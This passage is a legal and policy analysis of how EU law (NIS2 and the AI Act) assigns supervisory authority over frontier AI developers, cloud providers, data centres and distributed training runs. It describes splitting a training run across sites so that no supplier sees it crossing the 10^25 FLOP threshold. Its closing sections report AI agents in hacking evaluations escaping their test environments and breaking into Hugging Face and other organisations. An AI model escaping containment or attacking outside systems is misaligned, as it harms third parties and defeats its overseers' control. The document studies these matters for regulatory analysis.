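The two definitions are nearly identical, however. Both cover services that search, in principle, all websites and return results in any format. The main difference is that the DSA requires an "intermediary service", while NIS2 requires only a "digital service", a wider category. A developer would struggle to argue that its chatbot was a search engine under the DSA but not under NIS2. The NIS2 definition does not depend on user numbers, so the same reasoning would also apply to web-searching chatbots with far fewer than 45 million users.

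The supervising state might still differ between the DSA and NIS2. Under the DSA, a provider's main establishment is its head office or registered office, where it exercises its main financial functions and operational control. Under NIS2, the first test is where the provider makes its cybersecurity decisions. A developer that ran its European business from Dublin but made its European security decisions in Munich would have Ireland as its home state under the DSA and Germany under NIS2.

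ChatGPT's designation also does little to clarify whether APIs are covered. If a travel company adds a developer's web-search tool to its own app, users type their questions into the travel company's product and the developer's system runs the search. Either company might be the search engine's provider. If the tool searches only the travel company's own website, neither company is a search engine provider, because the definition requires access to websites in general.

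### A research organisation?

NIS2 also covers research organisations, and its description of them sounds much like a frontier developer. Recital 36 describes them as entities that focus the essential part of their activities on applied research or experimental development to exploit the results commercially, including by developing a product.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI devoted about half its computing to research and development in 2025, which gives this classification some support. But a developer with billions in sales can argue that its main activity is selling a product and that its research supports those sales, as a car maker's does.

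Research organisations are not among the eleven types with a single home state, so a developer with research companies in Paris and Munich could have a French supervisor for the first and a German supervisor for the second.

### Company size and the strictness of supervision

For the services discussed here, a company is normally large enough for NIS2 if it has 50 or more staff, or if its annual turnover and balance sheet both exceed €10 million. The EU generally includes linked companies' figures when measuring size, so a sales subsidiary with 20 employees can count as large if it belongs to a frontier developer.

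A cloud provider that exceeds the ceilings for a medium-sized company is classed as "essential" and faces stricter supervision. Morrison Foerster's *Easing the NIS2 Burden* gives the ceilings as fewer than 250 employees and either revenue of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. Search engines are listed in a separate annex of less critical sectors, and even the largest is classed as "important" unless a member state designates it as essential.

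The January 2026 proposal would raise the ceilings to include companies with fewer than 750 employees and either revenue of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million. If its API were a cloud service, an AI company with 400 staff and €100 million in revenue would then move from the essential category to the important one. A frontier developer would normally still exceed the new ceilings.

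### Models resold through a cloud marketplace

A cloud company can sell access to another company's model in several ways, and NIS2 has no special rule for resale. Classification is simplest when the cloud company runs the model on its own machines and signs the contracts with customers. In that case, the cloud company provides the service, and the developer supplies one component of it.

On healthcare, CCB similarly says that an organisation must provide a covered service itself to come under NIS2, so one that leaves treatment to outside professionals is not a healthcare provider. By analogy, a developer that only licenses its model to a cloud company would not be a cloud provider. But if a marketplace only advertises the model and collects payment, while requests go to the developer's own API, the developer is still providing the service.

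The provider is harder to identify in intermediate cases, such as when a cloud company signs the contracts but the developer's engineers operate the model on machines rented from that company. The healthcare analogy suggests that the developer is the provider, because it performs the service. But CCB considers hosting irrelevant to the cloud definition, so the seller could be the provider even when someone else operates the system. Both companies could also qualify, each for its own part.

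NIS2 may still affect a developer it doesn't cover. Organisations covered by the directive must manage security in their relationships with direct suppliers, so a covered cloud company that sells the developer's model may write security requirements into their contract. If the developer breaks them, the cloud company can sue or stop selling the model, but the authority enforcing NIS2 can act only against the cloud company.

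A cloud company's catalogue of models for business customers is not an "online marketplace", another of the listed types. NCSC-FI explains that the term covers only platforms where consumers conclude contracts with sellers other than the platform. This makes no difference to jurisdiction, because the cloud company already comes under the main-establishment rule.

### Downloadable weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without further help from the developer. People can run Meta's Llama models this way, for example.

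A developer that only publishes weights doesn't provide a cloud service, because it gives nobody access to a pool of computing resources. It also doesn't search the web for anyone. It probably isn't a managed service provider either. NCSC-FI says this category doesn't seem to include developing and supplying software for the customer's own use, because the customer hasn't outsourced any operation. The answer could change if the developer also ran or maintained the customer's installation.

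If ten firms download a model's weights and each sells access to the model through an API, all ten may be cloud providers, on the arguments already given. Each could have a different home state, while the developer would have none. The EU regulates the security of software products separately, under the Cyber Resilience Act.

A developer's own data centre may fall outside the rule because recital 35 excludes in-house facilities, but CCB does not extend that exclusion to services between companies in a group.

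### The invented developer

Assume that the San Francisco developer's group exceeds the size limits and that its security decisions and operations are all in California.

If the developer's Dublin company signs the API contracts with EU customers and the API is a cloud service, Ireland supervises that company. The decisions and operations tests don't identify a member state, so jurisdiction depends on headcount, and the developer's only EU office is in Dublin. The result is the same whether an authority examines the company alone or the whole group.

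If the San Francisco company signs the contracts itself, jurisdiction depends on whether the Dublin subsidiary counts as its establishment. Under the group reading, the subsidiary counts and Ireland supervises the company. Under the Italian agency's reading, it doesn't count, so the company must appoint a representative and comes under the jurisdiction of the representative's state. That state could still be Ireland if the company appointed its Dublin subsidiary.

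| Classification of the direct API business | Dublin company signs | San Francisco company signs |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud service | Ireland, as an essential organisation | Ireland or the representative's state, as an essential organisation |
| Search engine only | Ireland, as an important organisation | Ireland or the representative's state, as an important organisation |
| Research organisation only | None, because the Dublin company does no research | Probably none, because the company does its research in California |
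| None of the listed types | None | None |

If the cloud company runs the model and contracts with the customers for marketplace sales, Poland or Luxembourg supervises the cloud company's service, and the developer has no NIS2 supervisor for those sales. The developer could probably fall outside NIS2 altogether by closing its direct API to EU customers and selling to them only through the marketplace.

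## Who has authority over a training run spread across companies and countries?

NIS2 gives a member state jurisdiction over a person or a company, but a training run is a job that tens of thousands of chips perform for a few weeks or months. The run has no seat, management or staff, so the three tests for a main establishment cannot apply to it. The tests give each company a home state, and companies involved in the same run can have different home states.

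The question of who has authority over a training run matters less when a developer trains a model in one building that it owns, because an authority that can inspect the company can in practice inspect the run. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) note in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that developers historically trained large language models in a single data centre, but that this is changing.

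### How several data centres train one model

The usual method is data parallelism, in which each data centre trains a complete copy of the model on a different share of the data. The sites then exchange the changes to their copies, combine them, and continue from the same updated model. These exchanges used to need very fast links inside one cluster. Newer methods let each copy take many training steps between exchanges. According to Kryś and colleagues, these methods often reduce the need to synchronise by a factor of up to 500, so ordinary internet speeds may be enough.

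OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across several data centres, though the exact distances between the sites are not public. A large part of the reason is that hundreds of megawatts are hard to obtain in one place. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that Google introduced a network design in 2026 for AI work that needs more space and power than a single data centre has, and that Cisco and Marvell are developing equipment to connect sites in different regions. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but says developers will probably build multi-gigawatt sites first.

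None of these accounts describes a frontier run that crossed a national border, and the documented runs that did were much smaller. In *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*, Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (2026) trained one language model on three supercomputers: Snellius in the Netherlands, LUMI in Finland and Frontier in Tennessee. The model had 0.6 billion weights, almost 700 times fewer than Llama 3 405B. A coordinating program distributed blocks of training data, and the sites exchanged weights during training. Frontier completed 58% of the blocks, LUMI 32% and Snellius the rest. The model predicted unseen text less well than one the researchers trained at a single site, with a perplexity of 34.7 instead of 28.2 (lower is better).

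A Finnish order to switch off LUMI would not have stopped this run. Sites left the run four times, and each time it lost only the blocks that the site was working on, which the coordinator could give to another site. After Frontier and LUMI dropped out, Snellius continued the run alone.

Nobody fixed the sites' shares of the work in advance, either. Palanciyan and colleagues also modelled a longer run on LUMI and Snellius. LUMI did 30% of the work when neither machine had a significant queue, 61% when Snellius was busy for the first 40 hours, and none when LUMI was busy instead. Which country hosts most of a run may therefore depend on how busy each machine is with other users' jobs.

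Training data doesn't have to cross a border either. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) describes a system that trains models across three laboratories of the American nuclear-weapons agency. Only the weights cross the network, and restricted data stays at its original site. A country that controlled only data exports could not regulate such a run.

Kryś and colleagues call all of this "distributed" training, because one organisation coordinates the sites. They use "decentralised" for runs in which volunteers or paid contributors supply the machines and nobody is in charge, though they knew of no fully decentralised run in 2025. *Agora* (2026) describes a 40-day run that comes close. The company Pluralis Research organised it on 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer graphics chips, and split the model so that no participant ever held all the weights.

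NIS2 would miss nearly all of those contributors, who are neither listed providers nor medium-sized companies. But by the usual rule of thumb (six operations per parameter for each unit of text), training the 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion units took only about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 1/400 of the AI Act's threshold. Such runs are growing about twentyfold a year, according to Epoch AI, which still thinks their organisers are unlikely to gather a frontier developer's computing power this decade. Frontier models therefore nearly always have a company in charge, but that company's suppliers and sites can answer to other authorities.

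### The invented run, company by company

Suppose the San Francisco developer splits its run evenly between Finland and Texas. The American cloud company owns the accelerators at both sites. Leaving aside the AI Act, the companies have these supervisors in the EU:

| Participant | Part in the run | Supervisor in the EU | What the supervisor checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Provides the Finnish building, power and cooling | Sweden | Security of the data-centre service |
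| Cloud company in Finland | Rents out the accelerators | Poland or Luxembourg | Security of the cloud service |
| Warsaw security team, if a separate company | Watches the cloud company's networks | Poland | Security of the monitoring service |
| Developer | Designs and directs the run | None for training; Ireland or the representative's state if its API is a listed service | Security of the API and the systems connected with it |
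| Cloud company in Texas | Rents out the other accelerators | None | Nothing |
| Finnish site | Hosts half of the run | Finland | Land use, electricity and energy reporting |

The Swedish authority can ask who has keys to the building and whether the backup generators work. The Polish or Luxembourg authority can ask how the cloud company keeps intruders out and separates its customers' work. Neither can demand to know what the model can do, because their NIS2 powers are for enforcing security and incident-reporting duties. An authority that ordered the cloud company to take insecure machines offline would interrupt the Finnish half of the run, but the grounds for the order would be the machines' security, not the model.

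Which authority supervises the cloud service in Finland also depends on the contract. If the Luxembourg company rents out the Finnish machines, the table gives the result. But the developer and the cloud company's parent are both American, and they might sign a single contract in the United States for both sites. NIS2 applies to companies of the listed types that provide services or "carry out their activities within the Union" (European Union, *EU Directive on Cybersecurity*, 2022, consolidated text). Running thousands of accelerators in Finland looks like such an activity, so the directive would seem to cover the parent.

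It is harder to say which state would then supervise the parent. If authorities look at each legal person separately, and the parent has only machines in Finland, it may have no establishment in the EU. It would have to appoint a representative only if it offered services in the EU, and its customer is in San Francisco. The directive could then cover the parent without any member state clearly having jurisdiction over it. If the parent employed its own technicians in Finland, they might amount to an establishment, and Finland could become the home state. If authorities look at the whole group, Poland would again supervise the parent. NIS2 has no specific rule for a company that uses European machines to serve a customer abroad.

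No EU member state supervises the Texas half, because the site, its operator and its customer are all American. If the Luxembourg company also used the Texas machines to serve Europeans, its home authority could ask how it protected those machines, but could not inspect them without American consent.

This split weakens even the security supervision that NIS2 provides. Under data parallelism, both sites hold a complete copy of the model. If intruders copied the weights from the Finnish machines, the cloud company might have to report the theft to Poland or Luxembourg, but if they copied the same weights in Texas, it would not have to report the theft to any EU authority.

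### Counting operations at one site

Suppose the developer uses 30,000 accelerators, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, which is roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100 chip in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Chips are idle part of the time, until data arrives or other chips finish their work, so assume they achieve 40% of their peak speed. Engineers call this percentage utilisation.

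30,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 = 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP per second

The run performs about 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP a day, so it passes the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP on the tenth day and reaches about 10^26 after 100 days. Dividing the accelerators equally among several sites lowers the total for each site without changing the total for the run.

| Equal sites | FLOP per site per day | FLOP per site after 100 days | When one site alone passes 10^25 |
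|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 × 10^24 | 1.04 × 10^26 | Day 10 |
| 2 | 5.2 × 10^23 | 5.2 × 10^25 | Day 20 |
| 11 | 9.4 × 10^22 | 9.4 × 10^24 | Not within the run |

With two sites, a Finnish inspector who somehow obtained an exact count of operations would learn ten days late that the model had crossed the threshold. With eleven, an inspector couldn't tell from the count at any one site that the model had crossed it, even though the model finished at ten times the threshold. Someone would have to add up the eleven counts and know that they belonged to the same job. The developer knows this, and so does a cloud company that supplies all the sites, but not one of several competitors that each supply only some of them. NIS2 doesn't require any of these companies to report operation counts to a cybersecurity authority.

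A developer could deliberately spread one run over several cloud providers so that no provider sees a large job, which Kryś and colleagues call "compute structuring". Investigators might detect it from how much data the sites exchange and which internet addresses they contact, but the providers would have to share information. In INTELLECT-1, a run conducted over the internet, the sites synchronised only once every 38 minutes, and a developer that wanted to hide a run could lengthen the interval.

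Concealing a training run by splitting it across sites gets harder as the run grows. To keep every site below 10^25, a developer would need more than 100 sites for a run of 10^27. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI tracks, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing power equal to about 1.475 million H100s. If all of it were used to train one model at the speed and utilisation assumed above, it would reach 10^25 in less than five hours. Splitting a run to avoid detection therefore suits a developer near the threshold better than one at the frontier. A frontier developer's model will exceed the threshold anyway, and it is harder to determine who has the authority to act on that.

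### Where frontier computing is, and who owns it

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how much training compute the newest models used. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) says that frontier models' training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, but that data on closed models is limited after early 2025. Llama 3 405B, released in mid-2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Two more years of growth at that rate would give between 6 × 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP. This extrapolates from one model, but it suggests that the run in the arithmetic above would be modest by 2026 standards.

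The number of chips is better documented. Researchers usually give it in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same peak speed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that about 20 million had been sold by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. At that point, OpenAI could use about 1.7 million, Anthropic probably a million or more, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000.

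The largest AI data centres are American. In late November 2026, Epoch AI's list of 99 sites ranked Colossus 2 first by computing power, followed by OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Anthropic's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, Meta's Prometheus, and Microsoft's Fairwater in Atlanta. The list is incomplete. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that an earlier edition, with 86 sites, covered 44% of the world's AI computing power. Even a complete list would be unlikely to place European sites among the largest, because the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, finds that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than New Carlisle alone.

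*Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026) estimates that Europe, including countries outside the EU, had about 123,000 H100-equivalents at the beginning of 2026, or about 9% of the roughly 1.4 million in the United States. These totals are far below Epoch AI's, so the two sources must count different sets of machines, and the ratio is more useful than the totals. The paper projects around 3.2 million H100-equivalents for Europe and at least 19.4 million for the United States in 2030.

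Counting places instead of chips gives a very different result. Researchers at the University of Oxford surveyed nine large cloud companies and found 132 cloud regions (clusters of data centres that a provider runs together) with AI accelerators. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 27 of these were in the EU, 26 in the United States and 22 in China. Companies can evidently rent AI chips in many parts of the EU, but the count doesn't show how many chips each region holds or whether anyone trains a frontier model there.

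*人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), by the same researchers, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, separates three questions that people often combine when they ask whether a country controls its AI computing: where the data centres are, which country's companies own them, and which country's companies supply the chips. The Finnish half of the invented run takes place on Finnish territory, but Finnish companies own neither the building nor the machines. If the chips come from Nvidia, as most do, their supplier is American.

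Frontier AI developers often use data centres that other companies own. Oracle owns the Abilene site that OpenAI uses, and Amazon owns the New Carlisle site. Google and Meta mostly own their computing, but Epoch AI reports that Meta has also signed large contracts to rent from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. It also reports that Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. A frontier developer can thus be another's compute supplier. If xAI supplied compute through a company in the EU, that company could be a cloud provider with a home state under NIS2, even if its own model training had no home state.

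European policy could make cross-border runs more common. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele recommend distributed training to work around the small size of Europe's sites, because electricity companies connect several modest sites more readily than one enormous one, and developers can wait in several countries' grid-connection queues at once. Distributed training would not add chips, but it would let a developer combine existing ones. They also want the AI Office to monitor the technique and the EU to clarify how its rules on data protection and sovereignty apply to the data that sites exchange. A run across sites in Finland, France and Spain could involve three landlords and two cloud companies, each with a different home authority.

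### Data centres that developers own

When a developer rents computing, NIS2 at least covers the suppliers, but a developer that builds its own data centre may have no supplier to supervise. Meta is the clearest example. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) credits the company's own cluster with making its Muse models possible.

Under recital 35 of *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text*, a company that owns and runs a data centre purely for its own use does not provide a data-centre service. A developer that trained only its own models in its own building in Finland would fit that description. The exclusion is not entirely secure because, as Hogan Lovells' *The EU NIS2 Directive and intra-group IT services* points out, it appears only in the recital and not in the Article 6 definition. The law firm thinks national legislators and authorities should follow the recital anyway.

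The recital refers to one entity, so the exclusion does not cover services to a second company, even one in the same group. Hogan Lovells finds no "group privilege" in the directive. A separate company that runs the data centre for others in its group provides a data-centre service and comes under NIS2 if it meets the size limits. The rest of the group does not come under the directive merely because that company does. National laws may differ in marginal cases. A German draft of July 2025 would have exempted organisations for which the covered activity was a negligible part of the business, but Hogan Lovells doubted whether this was compatible with the directive.

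Suppose the San Francisco developer stops renting and builds its own data centre in Finland:

| Who owns and runs the data centre | Classification | Supervisor under NIS2 |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco company, for training only, while the Dublin company sells the API | In-house | None for the data centre |
| San Francisco company, which also sells the API itself | In-house, but the API may be a cloud service | Ireland or the representative's state |
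| Finnish subsidiary, for the rest of the group | Data-centre service | Finland, if it has no establishment elsewhere |

The last result assumes that authorities assess each company separately. If they assess the whole group, Ireland could replace Finland, provided the Dublin office had more staff than any Finnish one. In the second row, if NIS2 applies to all of a covered organisation's systems, as the Belgian authority holds, supervision would cover the training machines as well as the API.

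A developer can leave its data centre unsupervised by keeping it inside the company that trains the model, or choose a Finnish supervisor by setting up a subsidiary to run it. The chips, building and model would be the same either way. The drafters probably meant the exclusion for in-house data centres to cover ordinary companies' server rooms, where it makes sense because a break-in mostly harms the company itself. It fits badly when the servers hold a frontier model, whose theft could harm people who have never dealt with the developer.

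Heim and colleagues anticipated this problem in their proposal to make compute suppliers help enforce AI rules. Like NIS2, their proposal focuses on the legal entity that owns and operates the compute rather than the building, but it also includes companies that supply compute mainly to themselves. They think a developer should not be able to escape the rules by calling its compute internal.

### What the host state keeps

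Finland has no general supervisory role over the landlord or the cloud company under NIS2, although another member state can ask for its help. It still keeps the powers a country has over any large industrial site, some of which are strong, especially before the site opens.

The local planning authority decides whether the landlord may build, and can set conditions on matters such as noise, water and building size. Electricity matters even more. A single large AI cluster can draw as much power as about 250,000 European households, according to interface, a European think tank, and applicants in Europe can wait years for a grid connection. *The Compute Coalition*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, concludes from a model of investors' returns that how quickly a site can get power matters more than energy prices or tax incentives. A country that delays a connection can therefore decide in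 practice that a data centre goes elsewhere.

The authorities that approve a data centre's permit and grid connection have the most power over it before they grant them. The AI developer may not rent the machines until years later, in which case officials have no model to assess when they decide. In a power shortage, the grid operator might cut supply to the site and pause the part of the training run there, but it would treat other large electricity users, such as aluminium smelters, the same way.

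The EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires owners and operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to publish information about them every year, except for trade secrets. This covers energy and water use, temperature, waste heat, and the amount of data the site stores, processes and transmits. The Finnish half of the run, with 15,000 accelerators, would draw well over ten megawatts, so the directive would cover it. An expert could use the energy total to estimate the most computing the site could have done in a year, but not to tell training from inference or one customer from another.

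The EU also has a law on critical infrastructure, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive of 2022. Each member state identifies organisations on its territory that provide essential services, and Finland could include the landlord. But the directive exempts digital infrastructure from most of its own duties because NIS2 already covers that sector. Even if Finland named the landlord as critical, the landlord's main security duties would still come from NIS2, and Sweden would still supervise them.

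These laws all deal with the site's effects on its neighbours, the power supply or the services people depend on, and those effects are much the same whatever the machines are computing. If the cloud company replaced the training run with film rendering, the landlord would not need a new planning permit or grid connection.

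## How does the EU AI Act assign authority over frontier developers?

The AI Act regulates the model itself, unlike the laws on data-centre sites, and applies when a model is placed on the EU market. The European Commission is the only supervisor of companies in their role as providers of general-purpose models, so nobody has to determine which member state is a frontier developer's home.

The Act changed in summer 2026. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) dates from 8 July and took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It is therefore law, unlike the changes to NIS2 that the Commission proposed in January. (The single entry point for incident reports belongs to a different part of the Digital Omnibus, which is still under negotiation.)

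### Any provider that sells in the EU

Article 2 applies the Act to every provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the 2026 amendments, shows this rule in the current text. A provider is a company that develops a model, or has one developed for it, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. The San Francisco developer would come under the Act even if it closed its Dublin office and owned nothing in Europe.

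A provider places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU, whether or not customers pay. Recital 97 lists APIs, downloads, software libraries and physical copies among the ways to do this. A developer therefore places its model on the market when it opens its API to EU customers, even if the weights stay outside the EU. It also does so when it offers its own chatbot built on the model in the EU.

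This avoids the argument over whether a model API is a cloud service under NIS2. It also prevents the developer from escaping jurisdiction by selling to Europeans only through the cloud company's marketplace. The developer would still be the provider because it would be supplying its model for use in the EU through a reseller.

### Notification can come before training ends

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against intruders.

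A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP normally counts as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, once the model qualifies or it becomes known that it will. The Commission says this means providers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models.

The hypothetical run performs about 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP a day and passes the threshold on the tenth day. The developer planned a run of 100 days and about 10^26 FLOP, and Recital 112 notes that developers allocate computing well in advance and so can know the total before training is complete. The two weeks for notification would therefore start when the developer settled its plan, possibly before training began. If it had learned only on the tenth day that its model would be so large, it would have until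 day 24 to notify.

The duty to report falls on the developer, which knows the total compute for the training run, so splitting the run between Finland and Texas does not change what it must report. The weakness is that the Commission relies on the developer to count honestly, although it can classify a model on its own initiative if it learns about the model some other way. The developer can also argue that its model, exceptionally, carries no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

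### A representative who does not decide the supervisor

Article 54 requires a provider established outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU, by written mandate, before placing a model on the EU market. The representative checks that the provider has prepared the required documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. The AI Office can address the representative in addition to the provider or instead of it. If the representative believes the provider is breaching its obligations, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why. Providers of open-source models do not need a representative unless the model carries systemic risk.

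NIS2 also requires representatives, but under that directive the company's choice of country determines which authority supervises it. Under the AI Act, a representative in Lisbon answers to the same office in Brussels as one in Dublin. The San Francisco developer could therefore appoint its Dublin subsidiary just because the staff already know the business.

### What the Commission can demand

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and the Commission entrusts this work to the AI Office. National authorities can ask the Commission to act but cannot open their own cases under these rules. Companies that build products on a model have the right to complain to the AI Office about the model's provider, and a Scientific Panel of independent experts can alert the office to dangerous models.

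The powers become more intrusive from one article to the next:

- Under Article 91, the Commission can request documents and any other information it needs to check compliance.
- Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, if the information is insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk.
- Under Article 93, the Commission can require the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

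A Commission regulation in force since 10 August 2026 lets the Commission demand access to source code, weights and the infrastructure that hosts a model, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission can also ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and can require the provider to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market on a preliminary finding of infringement, before it opens formal proceedings. A provider has at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings that could lead to a fine.

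Article 101 sets the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the rules, for withholding information or access, or for ignoring a measure under Article 93.

Collecting a fine from a developer with no assets in Europe would be as hard as under NIS2. The representative's assets would not help, because fines under Article 101 apply to the provider. The Commission can instead restrict the model's sale in the EU, wherever the company keeps its money.

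### Article 75 and what stays national

An AI system, unlike a model, is a finished product such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. National authorities supervise most AI systems. The original Article 75 gave the AI Office powers over a system whose provider had also developed the underlying model. The 2026 amendment made these powers exclusive, with exceptions. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that the amendment also extended them to systems from any company in the model provider's corporate group, and to systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine.

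The AI Act's reference to the group settles a point that NIS2 leaves open. If the San Francisco company makes the model and its Dublin subsidiary offers a chatbot built on it, the AI Office supervises both the model and the chatbot, whether or not the two companies count as one. Either part of the rule could give the AI Office authority over ChatGPT, which the Commission has designated as a very large search engine.

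CADE also lists the exceptions. The AI Office's exclusive competence does not extend to:

- AI in products that have their own EU safety legislation
- certain high-risk systems in Annex III to the Act
- systems for law enforcement, border management or the administration of justice
- systems that financial institutions use, where financial supervisors are responsible

If a developer sold its chatbot as part of a medical device, national authorities would check the system. The European Data Protection Supervisor checks the AI systems that the EU's own institutions use, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*.

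A single product can have two supervisors. If a Spanish travel agency builds a booking assistant on a frontier developer's API, the AI Office supervises the model and the Spanish market surveillance authority supervises the assistant. If a fault in the model causes the assistant to mislead customers, the Spanish authority may have to ask the AI Office for help.

The AI Office also has wider investigative powers over systems than over models. According to Mondaq, the new Article 75a lets it conduct interviews and inspect a provider's premises, but only for systems in its exclusive competence. For models, it relies on requests, evaluations and corrective measures. It could therefore inspect the Dublin office when investigating the chatbot, but would have to request the records of the training run.

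### The first requests, in August 2026

The AI Office first used its enforcement powers in August 2026, the month it received them. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, dates the first requests for information to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq dates them to 29 August. The earlier date must be right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on Wednesday 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. Mondaq's date may refer to a later letter or be a mistake.

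The Commission sent two kinds of request. In one, it asked developers of some of the most advanced models how they protect models and buildings against theft, by people or by AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that not every provider received these questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with some. The other concerned copyright and went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

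The Commission did not name the recipients, but Arab48 (2026), a news site, reported that they included Chinese companies. A Chinese developer with no office in Europe would have no main establishment on which to base jurisdiction under an establishment test, but under a market test the AI Office can write to it as soon as Europeans can use its model.

According to Mätzler, the letters were titled "Simple request for information", and providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55. In EU investigations, a simple request is milder than a request by formal decision. The sources disagree about what happens to a provider that ignores one. Mondaq says that failing to reply about a model is punishable with the full fine under Article 101, and mentions freedom not to reply only for simple requests about AI systems. Euractiv reports that companies must answer,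 but that the Commission would send a second request before it could fine them for not replying. Article 101 penalises failure to comply with a request under Article 91 and does not distinguish between the two forms. False or misleading answers can lead to a fine in any case.

In October the AI Office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had hacked other organisations during tests. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes that the legal form of the letters is not public.

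The next step would be formal proceedings. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open them against both companies as early as December 2026 but might wait until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies. The Commission had not found that either company broke the Act.

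### How many people do this work?

A single supervisor needs enough staff to supervise the whole industry. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit that would use the new powers had 36 people in late July. A Commission official told Soares the same week that the AI safety team had 38 people and the regulation and compliance team had 34, out of 145 in the whole AI Office. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* had earlier reported 40 people working on AI safety. The sources probably counted slightly different groups at different times, but there are about 40 specialists on any of these counts.

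The Commission has proposed adding 38 posts to the AI Office, which would increase its staff by about a quarter, but the posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Even with them, the office may have too few staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

Outside experts make up for some of the shortage. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the Scientific Panel has 60 members and that the Commission has appointed Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate as lead scientific adviser. But most panel members work at universities, so they cannot replace full-time investigators. The Commission is also building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).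 Until those are ready, the Commission will presumably rely more on what developers choose to show it.

Because the AI Office alone handles this work, a developer cannot look for a more lenient or less busy authority in another country, but no national regulator can take over a case if the office is overloaded.

### Does the Act reach a model under test?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, could hack computer systems. Agents escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had accessed three outside organisations during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the resulting cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment.

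The Commission's main obstacle is Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development on a model before its provider places it on the market. The lawyers Constantin cites think this provision exempts the tests from the Act, and that the Commission therefore could not penalise OpenAI for what happened inside the company during an evaluation, however serious the consequences outside it.

The exemption does not apply to "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a deliberate trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to collect reliable data. An agent attacking a real company is arguably in real-world conditions, but the attack fits this definition poorly because OpenAI did not intend to test its agents on Hugging Face.

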